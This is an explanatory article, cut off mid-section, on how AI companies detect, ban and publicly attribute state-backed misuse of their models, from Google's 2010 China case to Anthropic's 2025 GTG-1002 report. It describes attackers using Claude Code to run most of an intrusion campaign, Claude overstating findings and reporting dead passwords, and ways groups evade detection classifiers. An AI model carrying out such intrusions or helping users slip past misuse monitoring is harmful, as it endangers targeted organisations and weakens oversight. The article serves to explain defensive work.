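# AI companies as security agencies: detecting, stopping and naming state-backed misuse of their models

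## What the role is, and who held it before 2024

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) look for governments and government contractors that use their models to break into computers, spread propaganda or watch dissidents. When a company finds such users, it closes their accounts, shares some of what it has learned with other companies and the authorities, and often publishes a report naming the country it holds responsible.

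Most people associate this work with a state security agency. An agency acts under a statute, and courts, ministers or legislators can correct its mistakes, whereas an AI company has only its terms of service. Its accusations therefore raise awkward questions about who authorised the company to make them, how the accused or anyone else could check them, and how much power the job confers as the models grow more capable. The practice is older than the models. A search company, several security firms and the large social media platforms developed many of its habits between 2010 and 2023, and many of the disputes about those habits also began then.

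### The basic terms

Misuse of a model is *state-backed* when a government body, or a contractor or group working for one, carries it out. For example, a clerk at a firm with an intelligence-service contract might ask a chatbot to fix the grammar of an email meant to trick its reader into giving up a password. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a study from a security policy centre in Geneva, distinguishes three legal categories: organs of a state (such as soldiers), private actors who exercise governmental authority, and people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. To attribute a hired hacker's work to a state, someone generally has to show that the state gave the instructions or had control. A company that sees only accounts and prompts (the requests that users type) will seldom see a contract. Where a tie looks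 likely but its form is unclear, *state-linked* is the safer term.

*Threat intelligence* means both the work of finding out who is attacking or misusing computer systems, how and why, and the reports that result. Johnson, Feldman and Witte (2017) stress in *Cyber-Threat Intelligence and Information Sharing*, a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, that raw information becomes intelligence once somebody has analysed or enriched it enough for others to base decisions on it. A bank's fraud team does this when it notices that forty customers received the same fake text message, works out how the scam operates and writes to other banks. The web address in the message is an *indicator of compromise*, a technical trace by which others can recognise the same attacker. A phone company that has the address can block it for all its customers.

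*Attribution* is a judgment about who is responsible, usually with a stated level of confidence. For example, a teacher might recognise the handwriting on an unsigned note and be fairly sure who wrote it. Attributing a computer attack involves separate questions: which machine it came from, who was using that machine, and who gave the orders. Evidence that answers one question does not establish the answer to the next, and many disputes over attribution arise because a company or its readers assume it does.

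An *influence operation* is an effort to sway opinion by deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes the deception as hiding who is acting or what they intend. If one office abroad writes twenty social network profiles that pose as residents of a town and object to a new port, that is an influence operation even if everything they post about the port is true.

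### A security agency's tasks, and a company's share of them

In a directive on cyber incidents, the White House (2016) listed how US federal agencies respond to a threat. They investigate, collect evidence and intelligence, attribute the attack, link related incidents, find further victims, look for chances to disrupt the attacker, and share information. According to Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*, the directive put the FBI and a Justice Department task force in charge of responding to threats, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims secure their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support.

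An AI company does a good deal of what is on such a list, though within narrower limits.

| Task | State security agency | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Interception, informants, warrants for records | Yes, inside its own service: prompts, outputs, account records |
| Detect | Across many networks | Yes, inside its own service; elsewhere it relies on tips |
| Attribute | Yes, with secret sources | Yes, from its own data, public sources and tips |
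| Disrupt | Arrests, seizure of servers, counter-operations | Partly: it bans accounts and improves its detection |
| Warn | Alerts to victims and the public | Yes: public reports, private notices to other companies and authorities |
| Prosecute or retaliate | Criminal charges, sanctions, cyber operations | No: it can only refer a case |

An AI company cannot compel another firm to hand over records, has no power of arrest and has no public mandate. A user it bans can open a new account or move to a rival's model. But the company already holds what users type into its own model, so it can read a suspect's messages without the judge's approval that a detective would ordinarily need. Privacy law and the company's own policies are the main limits on this access.

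Private firms did some of this work well before AI. Eichensehr's 2017 law review article *Public-Private Cybersecurity* described four tasks that the US government and companies already divided between them: breaking up networks of infected computers, repairing software flaws, attributing intrusions to states, and defending private systems against state attackers.

Some writers call technology companies "quasi-sovereign" because of such powers. In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr (2019) examined a suggestion by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that technology companies become a neutral "Digital Switzerland", and asked how far the comparison with a country holds. Eichensehr calls the companies "supplemental sovereigns", which govern individuals alongside states but lack territory, statehood and recognition by other countries as equals. The companies' users have no vote and can only leave.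 Eichensehr also cites the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods, who argued in 2018 that technology firms pose no serious threat to state sovereignty.

The term "security agency" fits a company that exposes state-backed misuse in one narrow respect. When the company publicly accuses a foreign government and shuts that government's agents out of its service, it makes the kind of decision that states have usually kept for themselves. *The Role of Private Sector Intelligence in a Divided World*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that reports making such accusations "can function as political acts". In other respects the term misleads, because the company has no power to compel anyone and is itself subject to compulsion by governments wherever it does business.

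### Private accusers from 2010 to 2023

The first prominent case came from Google, which detected an intrusion into its own systems in mid-December 2009. *A new approach to China*, which Google published on 12 January 2010, announced that the attack originated from China and that a primary goal seemed to be access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google had also discovered that outsiders were routinely reading the email of dozens of users in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. The outsiders had most likely tricked the users or infected their computers; they had not got in through a breach at Google.

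In its announcement, Google said the attack came from China but did not directly blame the Chinese government. A day later, Villeneuve (2010) wrote in *Google's New Approach*, a note for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that the government's role was unclear. Even so, in March Google stopped censoring its Chinese search service and sent users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) gave the attacks and new limits on online speech in China as its reasons. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, thought this somewhat resembled the way nation-states used to break off relations. The resemblance was limited, because some months later, as Eichensehr recounts, Google gave up the automatic redirection as a condition of renewing its Chinese licence.

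In June 2012, Google also began showing a warning banner to users it believed were targets of state-sponsored attackers. Facebook, Yahoo and Microsoft adopted similar warnings in 2015. Facebook's warnings reportedly first alerted State Department officials who worked on Iran that Iranian hackers had broken into their accounts.

Mandiant, an American firm that organisations call in after a break-in, went a good deal further than Google had. In February 2013 it published Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which identified a prolific hacking group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese People's Liberation Army. Three years earlier the firm had written that nobody could determine how far the Chinese government was involved. Now it laid out its reasoning in some detail:

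- Mandiant had followed the group into 141 victim organisations since 2006 and traced its activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served the district of Pudong.
- Over two years it watched the intruders log in to their own attack machines 1,905 times. In 97% of the sessions the keyboard setting was simplified Chinese, and 817 of the 832 internet addresses they used led back to China.
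- Public documents put Unit 61398 in Pudong too, with a large building, special fibre-optic lines from China Telecom and a requirement that its staff know English. Of the victims, 87% had their headquarters in English-speaking countries.

The evidence that the group worked from Shanghai is strong. Mandiant inferred the link to the army unit because the two shared a location and a kind of mission and had comparable resources. It admitted "one other unlikely possibility", that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was running a huge espionage campaign right outside the unit's gates. This joke was a fair point about probability, but in making it Mandiant also conceded that it had no order or payment tying the hackers to the unit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* recorded that China called Mandiant's report "groundless".

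Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with the report, including domain names and file fingerprints. It knew that attackers change their methods after reading about them, and that it would then have to find the attackers again. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (McWhorter, 2013), the announcement by the firm's head of threat intelligence, said that Mandiant had weighed this loss against the benefit to defenders and the need to establish publicly that the threat came from China. Anyone who publishes threat intelligence has to make a similar judgment.

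Mandiant may also have had government help with the finding. The company stated that its conclusions rested only on unclassified information from its own observations, but the journalist Shane Harris, cited in Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), reported that the US government had given Mandiant information that went into the report. Several other security firms have notified the government before publishing. Eichensehr calls the result "accountability confusion", because a foreign government that reads a company's accusation cannot tell how much the US government was involved.

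Eichensehr nonetheless defends private attribution. Companies tend to be faster than governments and to publish more technical detail. They also cover cases that governments avoid, sometimes because a government does the same kind of spying itself. Pressure to follow an accusation with sanctions or criminal charges can also deter a government from making one, and companies don't face that pressure. When the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate a break-in, the firm blamed the Russian government in June 2016. Other firms soon agreed. The US government also blamed Russia months later, then imposed sanctions, and in July 2018 a grand jury indicted Russian intelligence officers. Eichensehr argues that when there are many accusers, companies have an incentive to confirm or debunk each other's findings. The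 argument assumes that rivals can examine the same evidence, or at least evidence of the same attack.

But a firm that sells protection has a motive to make accusations, because they are good publicity, and no diplomat decides when they appear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence* points out that a firm that goes public can force a government to respond sooner and harder than it would like. Its example is the SolarWinds breach of government and company systems, which the security firm FireEye revealed. Nobody knows how long officials would have kept the breach quiet if FireEye had not revealed it.

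Social media companies took on this work under political pressure. After Russia used their platforms to try to influence the 2016 US presidential election, Senator Dianne Feinstein told technology executives in 2017 that they must act "Or we will". Her demand was not a legal mandate. Facebook, later Meta, began to publish its removals of what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning organised efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. The definition is based on conduct, regardless of what the accounts post or who runs them, so in principle it applies equally to every government.

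Meta's removal of an American network in 2022 tested that principle. Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) described the network alongside others from China and Russia. The American network had 39 Facebook accounts, 26 Instagram accounts, 16 Pages and two Groups. Its operators posed as locals in countries from Algeria to Kyrgyzstan and wrote mostly in Arabic, Farsi and Russian, praising the US military and criticising Iran, China and Russia. They posted during US business hours rather than those of the countries they addressed. They spent about $2,500 on advertising, and most of their posts drew little or no response from real people. Meta found links to "individuals associated with the US military".

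Meta is an American company, so its decision to publish this counts in favour of its even-handedness. It had also shared its findings with two outside research groups, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which described the network three months before Meta's report. However, Meta attributed the network to individuals without naming a unit, contractor or command, and did not explain what the links were. For the Russian network, Meta (2022) added an update in December that named two companies, Structura National Technologies and Social Design Agency. Meta may have had better evidence in the Russian case, or it may have been more cautious about its own government, but outsiders cannot tell which.

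### What commercial reports leave out

All these firms choose which findings to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tried to measure the effect of that choice in *A tale of two cybers* (2020). They collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial security firms and 71 from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab. They hypothesised that free public reports serve largely as advertisements for a firm's paid services. If so, firms should favour reports on ingenious attacks, victims who resemble paying customers, and attackers whom those customers already fear. Activists, journalists and charities (together, "civil society" in the paper) can rarely pay for protection, and simple tricks often work against them.

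The counts matched their expectations. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected the infrastructure of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. In 35 of the 40 cases where commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a state, that state was China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres, with far fewer reports, attributed six operations to those three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

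A low percentage does not by itself prove neglect, since nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The paper partly acknowledges this: independent centres have their own bias towards such victims, and counting reports cannot establish why firms wrote them. A comparison limited to one attacker is more persuasive. Commercial firms published 57 reports on APT28, a hacking group of Russian military intelligence, and 15 of them mentioned civil society. Yet in one APT28 email campaign that Citizen Lab analysed, civil society made up 21% of the targets, nearly as many as governments at 24%. Someone who read only the commercial reports would think that APT28 seldom targeted journalists.

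Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that if society finds the coverage insufficient, publicly funded government bodies should fill the gap. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay had already rejected that answer because they saw state security agencies as the main threat to civil society. They wanted foundations to pay for more independent research instead. AI companies do not depend on selling threat reports, so their bias may be different. But they have customers, competitors and a home government, and readers see only the cases the companies choose to publish.

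### What an AI company sees

Mandiant usually arrived after a break-in and worked from what the intruders had left behind. Meta could see fake accounts and their posts. An AI company can see an operation earlier, while it is being prepared. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes an intermediate phase in which the people behind an operation already have internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but have not yet released a finished product such as malware or a set of posts. During this phase they ask a model to debug code, invent biographies for fake people or draft articles. These requests can reveal the operation's purpose even when the finished product conceals it.

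OpenAI's case of CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, shows how an AI company can learn about a group's possible targets before a break-in. The group was already known for attacks on industrial controllers, including those of a water authority in Pennsylvania in 2023. Its operators asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of various industrial devices and for a list of the routers commonly used in Jordan. OpenAI inferred from such requests that the group was interested in Jordan and Central Europe, and identified more products that it might try to exploit. A security firm that starts work only after a break-in would have learned this later, or not at all if no break-in occurred.

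However, OpenAI did not learn who the users were from their prompts. It banned the accounts because what it called a credible source had linked them to the group. A question about default passwords isn't incriminating in itself, since maintenance engineers ask it too. A conversation with a model is good evidence of what somebody wants to do, but it often doesn't help much in identifying them, so attribution still relies on older kinds of evidence such as shared infrastructure, known fake identities and tips.

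Each company also sees only part of an operation. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed websites that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used the report to find related ChatGPT accounts, and saw that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then connected the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted Scotland. Operators also spread their work across several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language users who used ChatGPT to help with malware and deceptive emails, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not see what they then did with DeepSeek.

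Outsiders have a harder time checking an AI company's findings than they had checking Mandiant's. Any network administrator could search their own network for Mandiant's 3,000 indicators. But the conversations that led OpenAI to Jordan are on OpenAI's servers, and the public has only a table of one-line summaries.

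## February 2024 to October 2025: the first bans and how detection works

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups, which they tied to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft wrote in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it tracked more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them state actors. It had observed activity on servers and accounts that it knew the five groups used, and it passed this information to OpenAI, which looked for the same people among its users.

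| Group | Tie, according to Microsoft | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (overlaps with APT28) | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar; simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts; drafting deceptive emails; reading about known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Deceptive emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; code; ways to avoid detection |
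| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese state | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; text for deceptive emails |
| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese state | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; fixing code |

OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave state-backed groups only "limited, incremental" help. Most of the groups' requests were for help that a search engine, a translator or a colleague could have provided. Outside security experts had also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and found that it added little to what hackers could already do with public tools. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models.

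This was a reasonable judgment about the models of the time, but it was based on the requests the two companies had found, and neither could see what the hackers did with the answers. Both companies also had an interest in the result because they were assessing the danger of products they sold.

On the same day, Microsoft published rules under which it would cut off attackers who used its AI services and report publicly on what it had done. If it saw an attacker using another company's model, it would notify that company and share the data, so that company could verify the finding and act under its own policies. Microsoft wrote that its actions were in line with a White House executive order on AI safety, and OpenAI referred to a voluntary commitment. Neither company cited a law requiring it to look for foreign hackers.

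### From five groups to forty networks

In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five influence operations in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The operators generated comments and articles in several languages and invented names and biographies for fake accounts. Some also wrote replies to their own posts to make them look popular. A few carelessly published the model's refusal messages on their websites and social media accounts. In October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had stopped more than 20 operations since January.

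Google published its first detailed findings about misuse of its chatbot, Gemini, in January 2025. The research took place during 2024, according to TechTarget. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) recorded government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users. Iranian hackers used it most. Google counted more than ten Iranian groups, one of which, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. Iran also accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operations. Like OpenAI, Google found that AI made these groups more productive but did not give them new kinds of attack, and wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer" some people claimed.

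Google gave chapters to only four of the countries: Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. Fortune (2025) named the same four and grouped the rest as "over a dozen other countries". The choice resembles the one that Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay found in security firms' reports, though the four may have been the most active or the most interesting. The chapters do not cover any friendly governments among the others.

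A month later, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). By its own account, it had become the first AI research lab to release such reports a year earlier. The new report added a surveillance case, "Peer Review", in which users probably working in China asked ChatGPT to help with sales pitches and code for a tool to monitor social media. According to the pitches, the tool sent reports on protests in the West to the Chinese security services, a claim OpenAI could not verify. The code mostly specified a Meta model to run the tool.

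The main case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) was a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, and used Claude to decide whether each should like, share, answer or ignore a real person's post. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but had not confirmed that a state was involved. In 2024, OpenAI had banned A2Z, an operation focused on Azerbaijan and its neighbours. It later used Anthropic's report to connect A2Z to this business, which neither company could have done from its own records alone.

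OpenAI's June 2025 report described ten more cases, four of which appeared to come from China, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI put the total since February 2024 at more than 40 networks. That total includes everything the company had disrupted and reported, including scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar and Russian-speaking criminals, so the number of state-backed operations is smaller. The total also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish, so a rise from 20 to 40 does not show that misuse doubled.

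OpenAI still saw no new offensive capabilities in these cases, but other evidence had already begun to cast doubt on that judgment. In August, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into networks, steal data and extort at least 17 organisations. Claude had carried out much of the work and made some of the tactical decisions. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) revised the company's January findings, reporting that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains. APT28 was using malware against Ukraine that requested its commands from a language model while it ran. In a later report on the end of 2025, Google called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups. The "limited, incremental" judgment therefore applies only to 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases in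 seven areas of harm, from hacking to biological misuse.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* divides the company's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The other companies describe much the same process, though the order varies by case.

Detection often starts with a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of a particular kind of abuse. Anthropic's classifiers check what users ask and what Claude answers, before or after the user receives the reply. Otherwise the company starts from a lead, such as a tip from another firm or a published report.

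A single message is usually weak evidence. OpenAI places much of what it finds in a "gray zone", where translating a text, changing some code or building a website could be part of an attack or an ordinary job. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers in its October 2025 cases mostly made requests that looked innocent and probably assembled the results elsewhere. The companies therefore look for patterns across many conversations. One of Anthropic's methods is *hierarchical summarization*, in which a model condenses each exchange into a short summary and then summarizes the summaries to describe what a user has been doing overall. Someone who asks how to list the programs running on a computer is probably a technician, but an investigator should look at the account if the same person also wants to disable the antivirus software and write a flattering email to a Taiwanese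 chip engineer.

The investigator then looks for related accounts. In May 2024 an outside security team told OpenAI that a suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, was sending OpenAI employees emails with malware attached. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed support. OpenAI examined the servers and other infrastructure behind the emails, found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure, and banned them. In a later case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent deceptive messages. A shared payment card could also link accounts.

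Behaviour provides weaker links. OpenAI noticed that the "Peer Review" users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. But Taiwan and Singapore keep the same time as Beijing, and many people there write in Chinese. In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose use of Korean, working hours and subjects all fitted what security firms knew about North Korean hackers. The language and hours would also fit many South Koreans, so OpenAI was right to say that it could not independently attribute the accounts.

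Checking against outside evidence can change the conclusion. In early 2025 OpenAI found accounts that wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. The comments looked like the work of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network, and OpenAI said it might have settled on that explanation if it had seen only the comments. But the same accounts had also written long articles in Spanish that criticised the United States. OpenAI found these articles on news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, often published on the day the accounts generated them. Some of the bylines led to a Chinese company that nobody had linked to deceptive social media activity before.

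The company may also name a state if the evidence allows, a step that came under much closer scrutiny from autumn 2025. It bans the accounts whether or not it names a state. The effects of a ban vary. After OpenAI banned the A2Z accounts in June 2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting throughout the European, British and French election periods. In 2025 it banned a network that wrote about the South China Sea, but part of the network kept posting on X. One drawback of a ban is that investigators can no longer see what the user is planning.

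The company then uses the case to improve its detectors. After the extortion case, Anthropic built a classifier for that type of activity, and Google says it uses its cases to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini itself. The company also shares indicators of compromise with other firms and, in some cases, with the authorities. For example, OpenAI found web addresses for unknown malware in code that suspected North Korean users were debugging. It removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security vendors can now detect the malware reliably, which protects people who have never used ChatGPT.

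OpenAI's investigators used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise the SweetSpecter conversations. The company reported that its tools had cut some steps from days to minutes, but that people still had to exercise judgment throughout. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that includes policy specialists, data scientists, engineers and threat analysts.

Attackers adapt to all of this by opening new accounts, hiding their location, giving false reasons for their requests and dividing a task among several models. Some also remove stylistic habits that readers associate with AI. One scam network, for example, told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes. SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?* points out that a group can also avoid the companies by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Published cases therefore probably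 over-represent careless groups and those that wanted a stronger model than they could run themselves. In one careless case, an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of its control server and its encryption key, and Google used these to disrupt the wider campaign.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

State-backed attackers are a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users, so even an excellent classifier is unreliable on its own. An example with invented numbers shows why.

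Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 5,000 are state-backed attackers. Its classifier catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It will flag 4,950 attackers and 499,995 innocent users. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is 4,950 divided by 504,945, or slightly under 1%.

Now suppose the company runs a second check that looks at each flagged user's conversations together. It keeps 90% of the attackers flagged and clears 99% of the innocent users.

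| Invented example | Attackers | Innocent users | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 5,000 | 499,995,000 | 0.001% |
| Users the classifier flags | 4,950 | 499,995 | 1% |
| Users the second check keeps | 4,455 | 5,000 | 47% |

The second check makes human review feasible. If each case took two hours, reviewing the first list would take more than 500 investigators a year, and reviewing the second would take about ten. But more than half of the people on the second list are still innocent, so a company that automatically banned everyone on it would wrongly shut out 5,000 people.

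These figures also overstate how well the second check works, because they assume its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Some innocent people do work that looks suspicious at any level of detail. Both checks might well wrongly flag a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems.

Anthropic has said that its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons flagged some harmless discussions of current events. The company recognized these false alarms when it used hierarchical summarization to review several flagged conversations together. The worrying requests that the classifier caught came from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that the company had switched it on.

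A good tip makes the classifier's flags far more reliable. If half the accounts on a list from Microsoft belong to attackers, the same hypothetical classifier will be right about 99.9% of the time when it flags one. This helps explain why the hacking cases of 2024 so often began with outside information. But tips concern groups that somebody is already watching, so a company that depends on them will keep finding familiar adversaries while an unknown group stays hidden among half a million false alarms. And if a tip is wrong, the classifier may do little to correct it, because an innocent engineer's questions can look much like a hacker's.

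The companies could publish how often they reverse a ban without revealing their detection thresholds, which would help attackers. OpenAI's October 2025 report counts the networks the company disrupted but gives no figure for mistaken bans.

### Measuring how far propaganda spreads

For influence operations, the companies also try to judge whether anyone paid attention. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo later joined OpenAI and is one of the named authors of its October 2025 report. As defined by Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, the categories are:

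1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence.

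The scale relies on what outsiders can observe, so an investigator can apply it as soon as an operation is discovered, and others can repeat the assessment. OpenAI placed none of the first five influence operations it reported above Category Two, nor any of those it found posting about elections in 2024. The case in its October 2024 report that attracted the most attention was a hoax about the use of AI.

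Because the evidence is public, outsiders could correct one of OpenAI's ratings. In October 2024 the company placed "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the websites to add material without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two a year later. By then the operation's main X account on Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

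The hacking cases lack a comparable scale, so readers have to accept the company's word on whether a model gave an attacker anything new.

The Breakout Scale measures spread, not persuasion. A false story that reaches fifty undecided voters in a village may matter more than one that a million people scroll past. The top category is also odd because an operation can apparently reach it by calling for violence, even without an audience. Anthropic ran into a more practical difficulty with the influence business it exposed in 2025. The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but the operator aimed to promote moderate political views through long-term engagement rather than go viral. Anthropic called for new measures for this kind of work. In response, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also considers how far fake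 accounts have become part of a community and what happens in conversations between one person and an AI.

### The privacy cost

To investigate an account, a company has to read messages that its users thought only a machine would see. OpenAI's investigators saw how a scam centre in Myanmar assigned desks and dormitory beds, and that some of its workers had asked about the penalties for online fraud. In the "Peer Review" case, they read what looked like an end-of-year performance review in which the writer took credit for sending deceptive emails on behalf of clients in China. According to SecurityWeek, companies can sometimes track individual hackers, and the legal and ethical questions about this policing remain open.

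People who are not suspects lose privacy too. Scammers pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked for replies, so investigators who read those conversations also read the victims' words. The extortionist Anthropic caught had used Claude to analyse stolen financial records. As the base-rate example suggests, a system that looks for rare attackers will also flag many innocent people's conversations for someone to review before it clears them.

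There are also good reasons for AI companies to examine private conversations. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The proposed tool would compare travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people on a high-risk list were travelling. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. The company learned of the plan by examining a private conversation, and the people the tool would have tracked had a strong interest in someone doing that.

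The companies have set some limits on how they search and handle conversations. OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour, partly to avoid disrupting the work of ordinary users, and it removed identifying details before it shared the malware addresses. Anthropic's summaries let its staff see what an account is doing without opening every conversation, and the company restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original text. None of these limits requires anyone outside the company to approve a search.

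Anthropic's August 2025 report also illustrated its cases with simulated prompts and a simulated ransom note written by its own team. This kept the attackers' conversations and the victims' data out of public view, but readers could not use those illustrations to check Anthropic's account.

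## Autumn 2025: a Chinese state group is blamed and the evidence is disputed

In November 2025, three months after its report on the extortionist, Anthropic announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies in several countries. It said Claude had carried out most of the operation with little human help. The announcement included almost no evidence that outsiders could use to check who the hackers were, and much of the argument that followed was about this omission.

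### The GTG-1002 operation

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. GTG numbers are the company's internal labels for actors it has seen misusing AI, and this one did not match any hacking group that other firms had already described.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, when an alert from one of its automated systems led staff to investigate. These systems include classifiers and YARA rules, which search for patterns that analysts have linked to malicious activity. Over the next ten days, staff determined the operation's extent, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.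 Anthropic confirmed that they had got into "a handful" but did not name any of the 30.

The hackers had built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, that started many copies of Claude Code, gave each one tasks and kept track of the results. The copies could use ordinary open-source tools for testing security through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other programs. The work then went through six stages.

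| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Very little | Chose the target and started the framework |
| Exploring | Listed the target's systems and possible weaknesses, at several organisations at once | Reviewed the results |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness | Approved the attack |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
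| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Recording | Wrote up the whole operation | Apparently handed access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It based the estimate on the pace and pattern of requests, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. The report does give times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and a person took five to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time spent in these examples, so the estimate is plausible and may even be low.

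However, this count leaves out the time it took to build the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which reported Klein's remarks, also counted at least four steps at which a person had to check Claude's output or send Claude back to work. Klein thought the same operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, summed it up fairly when he said that the balance was shifting towards automation but people still directed the key parts.

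Claude was also an unreliable hacker. It frequently overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it told them, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic did not publish an error rate. Anthropic's investigators presumably had to be careful too, because the evidence they analysed included Claude's write-ups of the operation, and they used Claude for much of the analysis.

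### The grounds for blaming China

The full report gave no reasons for attributing the operation to China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Klein then gave some reasons to CyberScoop. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave others to Congress on 17 December, under oath. House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the published record of that hearing. Between them, Klein and Graham described four kinds of evidence:

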